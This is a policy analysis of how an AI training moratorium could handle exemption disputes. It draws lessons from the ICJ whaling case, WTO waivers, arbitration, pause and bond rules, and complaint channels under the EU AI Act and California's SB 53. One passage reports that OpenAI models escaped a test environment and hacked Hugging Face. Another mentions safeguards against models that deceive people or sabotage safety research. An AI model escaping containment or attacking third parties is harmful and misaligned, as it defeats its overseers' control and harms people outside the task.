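In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of member governments set up under a 1946 convention, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, so under the convention's rules the moratorium did not bind it. Japan withdrew the objection in 1986, which Australia attributed to US threats of trade sanctions. The moratorium applied to Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in 18 years.

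Japan relied on Article VIII of the convention, which allows any member government to give its nationals special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and to set whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit". The Commission's Scientific Committee reviews the plan beforehand but cannot refuse it. Individual countries still issue these permits, as the Council of the European Union noted in a 2026 paper. So the applicant's own government decides on the exemption, and no other member has a vote or a right to object.

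In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with JARPA II, which had yearly targets of 850 minke whales (give or take 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Sixty-three participants in the Scientific Committee declined to review the plan because the committee had not yet finished assessing JARPA, but Japan still issued the permits.

Australia sued on 31 May 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling in disguise, and New Zealand intervened. On 31 March 2014 the judges ruled 12 to 4 that the permits did not qualify for the exemption. The dissenters included the Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada.

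### Why Japan lost

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice accepted that Japan's whaling programme, JARPA II, was broadly research, without defining scientific research or deciding whether the programme was good science. It then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, and expected Japan, as the state that had granted the permits, to explain its decision. Japan first argued that judges could look only for arbitrary decisions or bad faith, but by the end of the hearings it accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable.

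Japan could not explain why it needed 850 minke whales. One aim was to study competition among the three species, but the plan calculated the minke target over six years and the other two targets over 12. A shorter period generally requires more whales. Japan's own expert called the six-year period "arbitrary". The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could use non-lethal methods instead.

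The programme's record also counted against Japan. The ships killed about 450 minke whales a year on average, 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and no humpbacks, yet Japan never revised its objectives or its targets. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". The judges held that such motives do not disqualify a programme, but that its research objectives alone must justify its scale.

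The same test would work fairly well on the medical run. Judges could ask Canada why the model needs 5×10^24 FLOP, and whether the developer first tried a run of 9×10^23, which needs no exemption. They could assess the answers without forecasting the model's abilities.

But the test measures how well a project fits its purpose, so it is better at detecting pretexts than dangers. A sincere, well-designed medical project would pass it and could still produce a dangerous model. Australia did not claim that Japan's catch would harm whale stocks, so the judges did not have to weigh that kind of risk. They also had seven seasons of results to compare with the plan, whereas a single training run has no such record until it is over.

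### A new programme, then withdrawal

The Court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and to grant no more under that programme. It refused Australia's request for a general order against unscientific permits, because the convention already forbade them. It said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering any future permits.

Japan obeyed the order and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then started a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. According to the Institute of Cetacean Research, the foundation that conducted the research, the ships caught 333 in each of four seasons. The BBC's *Japanese whale hunters kill 122 pregnant minke* describes this as a two-thirds cut, which is true of the target. The actual catch was about a quarter below the JARPA II average, and more than three times the 103 whales caught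 in 2012–13.

Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* reports that reviewers of the new proposal found it did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. In a joint statement published by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, a group of governments complained that Japan had not shown due regard for the Court's guidance. But they could no longer go back to the Court, because on 6 October 2015, before the first ships sailed, the Government of Japan (2015) had excluded from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction any dispute about research on, or exploitation of, "living resources of the sea". Japan wanted such disputes to go through the procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea instead. No state appears to have used those procedures against NEWREP-A.

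In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention on 30 June 2019. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) blamed members that cared only about protecting whales and had never properly reconsidered the moratorium, which the Commission was supposed to do by 1990. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) adds that the Commission had just rejected a Japanese proposal for members with different views to coexist. Neither explanation mentions the judgment, so it is hard to say how much the judgment contributed.

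When Japan left the International Whaling Commission, it stopped whaling in the Antarctic, as Australia had wanted, but began commercial whaling in its own waters. It added fin whales to the hunt in 2024, according to Reuters' *Japan to start hunting fin whales after five years of commercial whaling* (2024). The campaign group Friends of Animals, in *boycott japan*, gives the 2026 quota as 412 whales, including 58 fin whales. That one-year fin whale quota is more than three times the number JARPA II killed in seven seasons.

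Leaving either draft AI treaty would mean giving up large chip clusters, so a government that lost a case would be more likely to replace the condemned project with a similar one, as Japan did in 2015, than to withdraw. A treaty could make this harder by requiring the government to show what had changed before a successor project received an exemption.

### Consent to the Court's jurisdiction

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. States can consent by agreeing to send it a single case, by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court, or by making a general declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in disputes with any state that has done the same. The whaling convention has no such clause, but Australia had made a declaration in 2002 and Japan in 2007.

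Each side can also rely on exceptions in the other's declaration. Australia had excluded disputes connected with undecided maritime boundaries, and Japan argued that this covered whaling in waters that Australia claims off Antarctica. All 16 judges rejected the argument because Japan claimed no waters there, so the two countries had no boundary to settle.

Australia did not have to prove that Japan's whaling had injured it. Japan did not contest Australia's standing, and in 2012 the Court had allowed Belgium to sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture simply because both were parties. Members of a moratorium would have at least as strong a common interest in each other's compliance.

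The United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946. In April 1984, it tried to exclude disputes about Central America with immediate effect, three days before Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels. The Court held the United States to its earlier promise to give six months' notice. The United States withdrew its acceptance in October 1985, effective the following April, and has not renewed it. In 2018, it announced that it was leaving two treaties that Iran and Palestine had used to sue it.

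China has no declaration in force either. The Nationalist government made one in 1946, but the People's Republic disowned it in 1972. China usually rejects treaty clauses that would send disputes to the Court. Both countries joined the Genocide Convention, for instance, with a reservation that prevents other states from suing them there without their consent.

Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In 2017 it excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consent and take part. India's 2019 declaration excludes measures it takes for national security. Governments could add similar exceptions for AI within a day, since many declarations, including Japan's, allow changes with immediate effect. Such a change does not end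 a case that has already begun, so a challenger has a reason to file without warning.

The two draft AI treaties do not mention the Court, but that would not rule out a case there. The Court has heard a case under the whaling convention, which does not mention it either. The Netherlands and Canada have both made declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, so the Dutch government could probably sue Canada over the medical run, subject to Canada's exceptions. It could not sue the United States, which has no such declaration, over a run a hundred times larger.

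Canada would also have a defence that Japan lacked, because an international review body would have granted the exemption. The Dutch could not sue that body, since only states can be parties before the Court. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation avoids this problem by having a council of governments rule on disputes between members and allowing the losing state to appeal to the Court. Four Arab states brought such appeals in their airspace dispute with Qatar, and the Court decided them in July 2020, two years after they were filed. The United States and China both belong to this convention, so they have accepted the Court's jurisdiction over some technical disputes.

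A judgment against either of them would still be hard to enforce. The Security Council can act when a state ignores the Court, but both have a veto there. The United States vetoed a resolution in 1986 that called on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment.

### Waivers in the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can ask to be excused from a trade rule. A council of all members has up to 90 days to consider the request. If members cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can grant a waiver, but in practice they decide by consensus. Reaching consensus can be slow. India and South Africa proposed a waiver of patent and other rights over Covid-19 products in October 2020, and members agreed on a much narrower measure for vaccines in June 2022.

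A waiver must state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, its conditions and its end date. Members review any waiver of more than a year annually and can change or end it. For trade in goods, another member can also bring a formal complaint if the country with the waiver breaks its conditions, or if the waiver harms the complainant even though the country is meeting them. In the second case, the country can keep the measure, but the panel can recommend an adjustment, such as compensation. An AI moratorium could similarly let a rival that lost out from a lawful exemption claim an equivalent one without accusing anyone of cheating.

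Judges can also hold a state to the terms of its waiver. In 1994 European governments received a waiver to favour bananas from former colonies. Ecuador, the United States and three other countries complained in 1996, and in 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the waiver covered preferential tariffs but not the way Europe divided up its import quotas.

The World Trade Organization's dispute system depended on its Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 and has had no members since November 2020. Appointments need consensus, and the United States blocked them, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. Panels still hear cases, and their reports take effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject them, but not while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore prevent a binding result by filing an appeal that no one can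 hear. The United States did so in January 2023, after panels rejected its claim that national security justified its steel tariffs. The European Union responded to the lack of a working appeals process by giving itself the power to retaliate without a final ruling.

More than 50 WTO members, including China, the European Union, Canada and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration in place of the appeals the WTO can no longer hear, with awards normally due within 90 days. China has therefore accepted compulsory arbitration in trade. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU and against China on key points in a dispute over Chinese court orders in patent cases. The United States has not joined the agreement.

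The dispute over AI chips shows how far the leading powers will let such a system go. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American restrictions on advanced chip exports. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security, and the case seems to have gone no further than consultations. The drafters of a moratorium could keep its tribunal from running out of judges, as the WTO's Appellate Body did, by letting judges stay in office until members agree on replacements. But they could not stop a government from calling its own training run a matter of national security.

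### Arbitration with short deadlines

When the EU sought another waiver in 2001, Latin American banana exporters insisted on a timetable for arbitration. Once the EU announced its new tariff, they had 60 days to ask for arbitration, and the arbitrators had 90 days from their appointment to decide whether the tariff would preserve the exporters' access to the market. If they found that it would not, the EU could try again, and the arbitrators had 30 days to judge the new proposal. If the EU failed a second time, the waiver would stop covering bananas.

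The arbitrators rejected the first tariff in August 2005, four months after the request, and the second that October. The waiver then lapsed for bananas as agreed, without another vote. But the EU introduced a third tariff in January 2006, and the exporters had to litigate again before a settlement in December 2009 ended the dispute.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a rapid procedure for labour complaints about a single workplace, the closest of these examples to a dispute about one data centre. A panel can visit the site, and the complaining government can withdraw trade benefits from the site's products. After some earlier steps, the panel has about two months to visit and decide. The United States requested the first panel, on the San Martín mine in Mexico, in August 2023. In April 2024 the panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction, mainly because the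 dispute was older than the agreement.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is much quicker when a coastal state detains a foreign ship. The ship's flag state can ask the judges to order its release on payment of a bond. In the Tribunal's first case, St Vincent and the Grenadines applied on 13 November 1997 for the release of the tanker *Saiga* from Guinea, and won 21 days later, on 4 December. The judges could rule quickly because they did not have to decide whether Guinea had been right to arrest the ship, a question they settled only in July 1999. Guinea did not release the ship until the end of February 1998, so complying with the order took longer than the medical run would.

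How quickly arbitrators can rule seems to depend on how narrow the question is. They could probably decide within a month whether a run exceeds its declared FLOP or uses a technique that is not on the approved list. It would be much harder to decide whether the model would be dangerous, and a month is a short time to choose experts and give them access to the training code. A deadline also doesn't help if a government refuses to appoint an arbitrator. The treaty would need to let someone else make the appointment, as the director-general of the WTO could in the banana arbitration.

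### Time and remedies compared

| Forum | Time in an actual case | Binding force | Technical competence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | 3 years 10 months (whaling) | Final, if both states have consented | General judges, who can hear scientists | Order to revoke permits |
| WTO panel and Appellate Body | 19 months (first banana case) | None while an appeal is pending, so the loser can now block it | Trade specialists, who can consult experts | Change of policy, then authorised retaliation |
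| Arbitration under a waiver | 4 months, then about 1 month (second banana waiver) | Binding | Trade specialists | The waiver lapses |
| Labour panel for one workplace | 8 months (San Martín) | Binding | Labour specialists, who can visit the site | Loss of trade benefits |
| Prompt release of ships | 21 days (*Saiga*) | Binding | Judges who know the law of the sea | Release on a bond |

The whaling case lasted 1,400 days, nearly 20 times the 71 days of the medical run. Suppose a challenge had been filed on the day training began and had followed Australia's timetable. On day 43, the judges would have set the deadlines for written arguments, when the run had already passed 3×10^24 FLOP. The challenger's main written argument would have been due nine months after the model was finished. Japan's whaling also continued throughout the case. Whether a court could order an approved run to stop during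 a case is a separate question.

A judgment that took years would be more useful against a standing exemption, such as one for safety research, under which developers might carry out dozens of runs over several years. JARPA II was also a continuing programme, so an order about future permits had an effect.

Arbitration over an exemption for a single run would have to begin before the training does. If states had 30 days to object to a proposed exemption and arbitrators had another 30 to rule, the medical developer would wait about two months to start a project that takes 71 days. The delay would matter less for a frontier run of four to six months, where a wrong ruling would also have more serious consequences.

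## May an approved training run continue while a challenge is pending?

If a challenge has suspensive effect, the contested approval does not apply until the challenge is decided, so filing a challenge stops the training run. Otherwise, the developer may continue training unless a judge or the review body orders a pause. Neither draft agreement gives challenges suspensive effect.

### Opposite defaults

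Filing a case in the EU courts does not suspend the decision being challenged. An applicant who wants a suspension must show that it has an arguable case, that it risks suffering serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and that its interests outweigh those on the other side. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable, because money can usually make up for it later.

Public procurement has the opposite default. Under EU law, a public body must normally wait at least ten days after announcing the winner of a contract before signing it. If a losing bidder asks a court or review board to examine the award during that time, the public body cannot sign until the reviewers have ruled on the challenge or on whether signing may go ahead in the meantime. In the United States, a prompt protest to GAO generally stops work on a federal contract, and GAO has 100 days to decide. The agency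 that awarded the contract can override the stop, for example in urgent and compelling circumstances. Without these rules, a bidder could win its challenge after a competitor had already done the work.

Under German law, an objection to an official permit normally suspends it, but lawmakers have made an exception for neighbours' objections to building permits, so a builder can keep building unless a court intervenes.

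Whether an appeal should suspend a decision by default depends on what is being appealed. Suspending a refusal would not help the developer, because the moratorium would still ban its run. Suspending a condition, such as a requirement to give inspectors weekly copies of the model, would free the developer from that condition until the appeal ended. An appeal against a safety pause should not suspend the pause, because the developer could then resume training just by appealing.

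### Orders from a court

If filing a challenge doesn't stop the run, the challenger can ask a court for provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect the parties' rights until judgment. The International Court of Justice will consider them if it appears to have jurisdiction and the applicant's claimed rights are at least plausible. The measures must also be linked to those rights, which must be at urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final decision.

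For decades, lawyers disagreed about whether the International Court of Justice's provisional measures were binding. In March 1999 the Court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and Arizona executed him the same day. Germany continued the case, and in 2001 the Court ruled that its provisional measures are binding. Governments might still ignore them, as Russia did when the Court ordered it in March 2022 to suspend its military operations in Ukraine.

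The Court made the LaGrand order within a day of Germany's request and the Ukraine order in 18 days. In 2006, Argentina waited 70 days, one day less than the medical run would take, for a decision on whether Uruguay had to stop building two pulp mills.

### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

Uruguay had authorised a Spanish company, ENCE, and a Finnish one, Botnia, to build mills beside the river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to go through a joint commission before allowing works that might affect the river. According to the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), Argentina argued that the treaty forbade construction until both countries agreed or the Court had ruled, which would have given its objection suspensive effect. It also feared that finished mills would be a "fait accompli". Uruguay replied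 that the mills were the largest foreign investment in its history and that stopping work would probably endanger both projects.

The International Court of Justice refused Argentina's request by 14 votes to one. The judges left the meaning of the treaty for the final judgment because they were not convinced that it would then be too late to remedy a breach. They saw no proof that construction itself would do irreparable damage. Pollution was not imminent, since Botnia's mill would not open before August 2007 and ENCE's not before June 2008. They added that Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks" of losing the case, and that the Court could still order it to modify or dismantle the mills.

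Uruguay also failed to get an order against Argentine protesters who were blocking the roads and bridges between the two countries. MercoPress (2007) reported that the judges again found no imminent risk of irreparable prejudice.

ENCE gave up its site, but Botnia's mill opened in November 2007. In April 2010 the Court held that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform the commission and to notify and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the mills. It did not find that Uruguay had broken its duties to protect the river from pollution. The judges refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill because they thought this was not an appropriate remedy for a breach of procedure. They also held, contrary to Argentina's reading, that once negotiations had failed, the treaty did not bar Uruguay from building while the Court considered the case.

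The drafters of a moratorium should therefore not expect judges to treat a challenge as suspending an approved training run if the treaty does not say that it does. Warning a developer that it continues at its own risk may not achieve much either. Uruguay built its mill at its own risk, broke the rules and kept the mill. That was probably fair, since the mill had not been shown to harm the river, and the Court could have ordered changes if the evidence had been different.

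The 2006 reasoning would fit the medical run less well, because a finished model is ready to use almost at once, whereas Botnia's mill was more than a year from opening when the judges ruled. An order to destroy the model also might not reach every copy. A judge could still say that training harms nobody until somebody uses the model, just as building a mill pollutes nothing until it opens.

### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

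A judge who rules on a suspension before knowing who is right can make two mistakes: letting a dangerous run continue or stopping a harmless one. If *p* is the chance that the challenge succeeds, the judge should suspend the run when

*p* × harm from continuing > (1 − *p*) × harm from suspending.

The American judge Richard Posner used essentially this formula for preliminary injunctions in 1986. Rearranged, it means the judge should suspend the run if *p* is greater than the harm from suspending divided by the sum of the two harms.

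The harm from suspending the medical run is easier to estimate. The developer's 2,048 chips provide 49,152 chip-hours a day. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), one index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, an idle day costs about $135,000 and a 30-day suspension about $4 million. At the higher price, the 30-day suspension costs about $5.2 million. EconoTimes does not name its indexes, but the figures look reasonable given that 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the trading platform Ornn put the price at $3.28 on 7 September.

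The true cost could be lower, because the developer could run existing models on the idle chips or let others use them. It could also be much higher, since staff still need paying and patients would wait longer for a useful model. The table shows the thresholds for suspensions that cost $4 million and $40 million.

| Harm if the run continues and the challenge was right | Suspend if *p* exceeds (suspension costs $4 million) | Suspend if *p* exceeds (suspension costs $40 million) |
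|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 80% | 98% |
| $10 million | 29% | 80% |
| $100 million | 4% | 29% |
| $1 billion | 0.4% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0004% | 0.004% |

If the possible harm is large enough, even a very weak challenge justifies a pause. For a harm of a trillion dollars, a one-in-250,000 chance that the challenge succeeds is enough to stop a $4 million project. Someone who believes that a wrong exemption could end humanity may refuse to put any finite figure on the harm, and then any complaint would be enough to stop a run. A treaty that used the formula would therefore also need a minimum for *p*, like the arguable case that EU judges require.

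### Why nobody agrees on the harm

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's economic output. If a wrongly exempted medical run had a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the judge should suspend the run if the challenge had at least a 4% chance of success. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, the expected harm would be $100,000 and the threshold would rise to 98%. A judge would have no evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

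Published estimates of AI risk do not settle the matter. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. They chose these figures to argue for a halt, and both describe the future of AI in general, not one medical model at five times the limit. The developer could reply that Scher and colleagues also estimate that between 50 and 100 models trained above the limit existed by mid-2025. Those models are fairly good evidence about a similar run with similar methods, but weaker evidence about one with much more efficient methods.

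The value of *p* should also include only the chance that a challenge succeeds because the model is unsafe, since a challenge can succeed for reasons unrelated to danger, as Argentina's did. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of winning, with 25 points coming from a claim that nobody consulted it properly and five from a claim that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would do $50 million of harm and a suspension would cost $4 million, the threshold for suspending the run is about 7%. A judge should compare that threshold with the 5% and let the run continue, because the review body could consult the rival properly and would probably approve the run again. Using the whole 30% would wrongly stop the run.

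### Checkpoints and copies

A training run is unusually easy to interrupt. Developers save checkpoints regularly because hardware often fails. Meta recorded more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. After a pause, the medical developer could load the last checkpoint and continue, losing almost nothing but time. A pause could also help decide the case, since the review body's technical staff could test the checkpoint for the abilities the challenger fears. Finding none would not be conclusive, because some abilities may appear only later in training.

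Reversing a completed run is much harder. If the medical model has 100 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the file is 200 gigabytes, and someone could send it over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in under half an hour. A court could order the developer to delete the model, but inspectors could confirm deletion only for the copies they knew about. The developer's staff would also remember which methods had worked. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models without destroying them, but others have often restored it with a little further training.

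This asymmetry is a good reason to suspend runs more readily than courts suspend building projects, but a suspension can still do harm. A developer that rents its cluster may have to give it up during a long pause and be unable to get it back. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand chips of every type had sold out, and that customers who had them would not release them despite higher prices.

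### Pause orders in the two drafts

Under both drafts, the technical staff can pause a run that shows "worrisome" abilities, along with the whole class of runs it belongs to, so a single bad result in one medical model could stop all medical runs. The pause lasts until the staff consider it safe to resume, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons. A state that thinks the exemption was a mistake cannot apply for a pause and has to rely on the staff to find a problem.

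The If Anyone Builds It treaty grants the power to pause a run in its paragraph on runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so it is unclear whether the power covers exempted runs, although any exemption requires the agency's oversight. The two-power agreement grants it in a paragraph that covers every run above 10^22 FLOP. But the American and Chinese vetoes presumably cover pause orders too, so the United States could cancel an order to pause an American run. China could respond by vetoing the exemption, which would leave the run above the limit without authorisation. The drafts require a state that discovers an unauthorised run to halt it until the technical body approves it. Canada could neither cancel a pause order nor veto an exemption.

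Emergency changes to the training limits, by contrast, lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. A similar time limit on pause orders would stop the staff from pausing a run indefinitely. In the two-power agreement, though, the Council needs consensus, so either power could end a pause of its own developer's run by withholding approval for thirty days. It would be better to let the technical staff renew the pause themselves, with written reasons each time, and to prevent either power from vetoing pause orders.

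### Continuing under restrictions

The most natural compromise between stopping the medical run and letting it proceed without restriction is to let it continue to 10^24 FLOP, the ordinary limit, which it would reach after about 14 days. If a rival challenged the exemption on the first day and arbitrators needed 30 days, the developer would lose about 16 days instead of 30, and the cost of idle chips would fall from $4.0 million to $2.1 million. The partly trained model would have used no more compute than the moratorium already permits. The treaty should encourage early challenges, because by day 20, for example, the run would already have passed the limit and this compromise would no longer be available.

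The developer could also finish the training but seal the model's weights (its learned parameters). It would encrypt every saved copy and split the key with the inspectors, so that neither could open a copy alone. But the chips need to read the weights during training, so the cluster would also have to be cut off from the internet, and engineers could fix problems only under supervision. Inspectors would also have to trust the hardware's protections, and researchers with physical access to machines have broken protections of this kind. Sealing therefore protects better against an impatient company than against a determined government that controls the building.

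A ban on deployment is cheaper but weaker, because the developer could still use the finished model privately. Both drafts allow clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than six times what a 200-gigabyte model needs, so the developer could run the model on unmonitored hardware. A ban would be credible only if the weights were also sealed.

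European competition law offers an example of such restrictions. In 2021 the American company Illumina bought GRAIL, a maker of cancer tests, while the European Commission was still examining the deal. The Commission made Illumina keep GRAIL as a separate business under independent managers, then prohibited the deal and ordered Illumina to undo it. The temporary restrictions kept the deal reversible, but they also bound Illumina for years. In September 2024, after Illumina had spun off GRAIL, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the purchase.

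### Who pays for a mistaken suspension?

A treaty could make the challenger post a bond before a suspension begins, and pay the developer from it if the challenge fails. This would discourage states from using repeated suspensions as a tactic. American federal courts normally require security from anyone who obtains a preliminary injunction, except the US government. Other governments would probably expect the same exemption. German law goes further in civil cases and makes a party that obtained an unjustified injunction pay for the resulting damage, even if it acted in good faith.

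The parties would need to agree on a price for idle chips. SemiAnalysis reported that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A developer that signed at the lower price would pay about $84,000 a day for its cluster but could claim $135,000 a day at the October 2026 rental price. In late 2026 S&P Global Energy announced daily assessments of H100 rental prices, which would give arbitrators an independent reference. Fixing the daily rate in the exemption itself would be simplest.

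Bonds would put challenges to the largest runs out of reach of poorer countries. Suspending the medical run for a month would require a bond of about $4 million, which most governments could afford. For a frontier run on 100,000 chips, which small countries have more reason to fear, the bond would be nearly $200 million at the H100 price and more for newer chips.

The review body could pay the compensation instead. Ten mistaken 30-day suspensions a year of projects the size of the medical run would cost about $40 million, almost half the annual budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate. A fund might cover that, but not suspensions of many frontier runs. For frontier runs, the exemption could state the longest suspension that the developer must accept without payment, so that the company could budget for it before training.

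## Should competitors and civil society be able to complain?

Under either draft, only member states can raise concerns. A rival company or campaign group that objected to the Canadian medical run would have to persuade a government to complain, and that government might not want a quarrel with Canada. The campaigners against India's nuclear waiver also depended on governments.

Most existing arrangements for AI give outsiders only a right to inform, even when officials call them complaint procedures. Outsiders can send evidence to officials, who may ignore it. A treaty could also give them a right to an answer, which would oblige officials to examine a complaint and reply with reasons, or a right to sue, which would let them challenge the decision in a court or tribunal.

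### The EU AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its work but does not have to decide it.

The European Commission's AI Office opened its own complaint channels in August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), complainants under Article 85 must identify themselves and receive a reference number. They cannot use the complaint form to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including risk evaluation for the most advanced ones. A member of the public can therefore complain about an AI product but not about a frontier developer's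 failure to assess its model.

Complaints about those duties come under Article 89. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build systems on another company's model. They must explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint. A rival developer would not normally qualify unless it also sold a product based on its competitor's model.

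Article 90 lets a scientific panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* gives the voting rule as a simple majority of the members, so 31 experts would have to agree. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to, even though it chose the experts itself.

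Engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer can use a separate secure inbox to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously.

No complaint through these channels seems to have produced a published result by the start of December 2026, and the panel does not appear to have issued an alert, though confidential handling would hide much of what has happened. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Office did not need a complaint to find the missing summaries,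 because anyone could see that they had not been published.

A Commission official told Joana Soares that the AI Office would monitor concerns raised by national regulators and citizens (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

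### Complaints against American developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

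OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests did not show. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. These concessions are awkward because under SB 53 the company wrote the rules it has to follow. The complaint was not conclusive either, since the watchdog could not run OpenAI's tests or read its internal assessments.

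The watchdog got a reply through the press but not from the state, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can enforce California's SB 53, by seeking civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The public can also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2025), but these reports are exempt from public records law. Outsiders can therefore give the state information but cannot enforce the law themselves.

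In November California did sue OpenAI over the July incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so the case does not show whether the watchdog's complaint had any effect. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The attorney general's office said it did not know the full scope of such incidents because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", and it asked anyone with information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An AI review body would have inspectors, but it too would learn some things only if an outsider or an employee spoke up.

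Four days earlier, four nonprofits had gone further and sued five developers themselves. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that they asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to counter the conduct it complains about, and the nonprofits say they have done so.

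A state's lawyers don't need to show such a loss. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Campaigners who think an attorney general has been too lenient can only ask again. In May 2026, more than 50 organisations urged California's attorney general to revisit his agreement to OpenAI's restructuring, citing new evidence from a trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

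### The Aarhus committee

The 1998 Aarhus Convention, whose members are mostly European, gives people the right to get environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. Since October 2003, any member of the public, including an NGO, has been able to complain to its Compliance Committee that a government is violating these rights. The committee's nine members serve as individuals, and both governments and NGOs can nominate them.

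The committee rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or outside the convention, and it considers whether the complainant has tried the national courts. The government then has five months to reply, and the committee publishes its findings. In its first two decades, the committee received around 200 complaints from the public and only a handful from governments. It rejected many at the start, but it seems to have found a breach in most of those it decided.

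Some of the committee's findings led to changes in the law. In 2010 it found that environmental lawsuits in Britain were too expensive. In 2013 England and Wales capped what most losing claimants in such cases would pay towards the other side's costs at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation.

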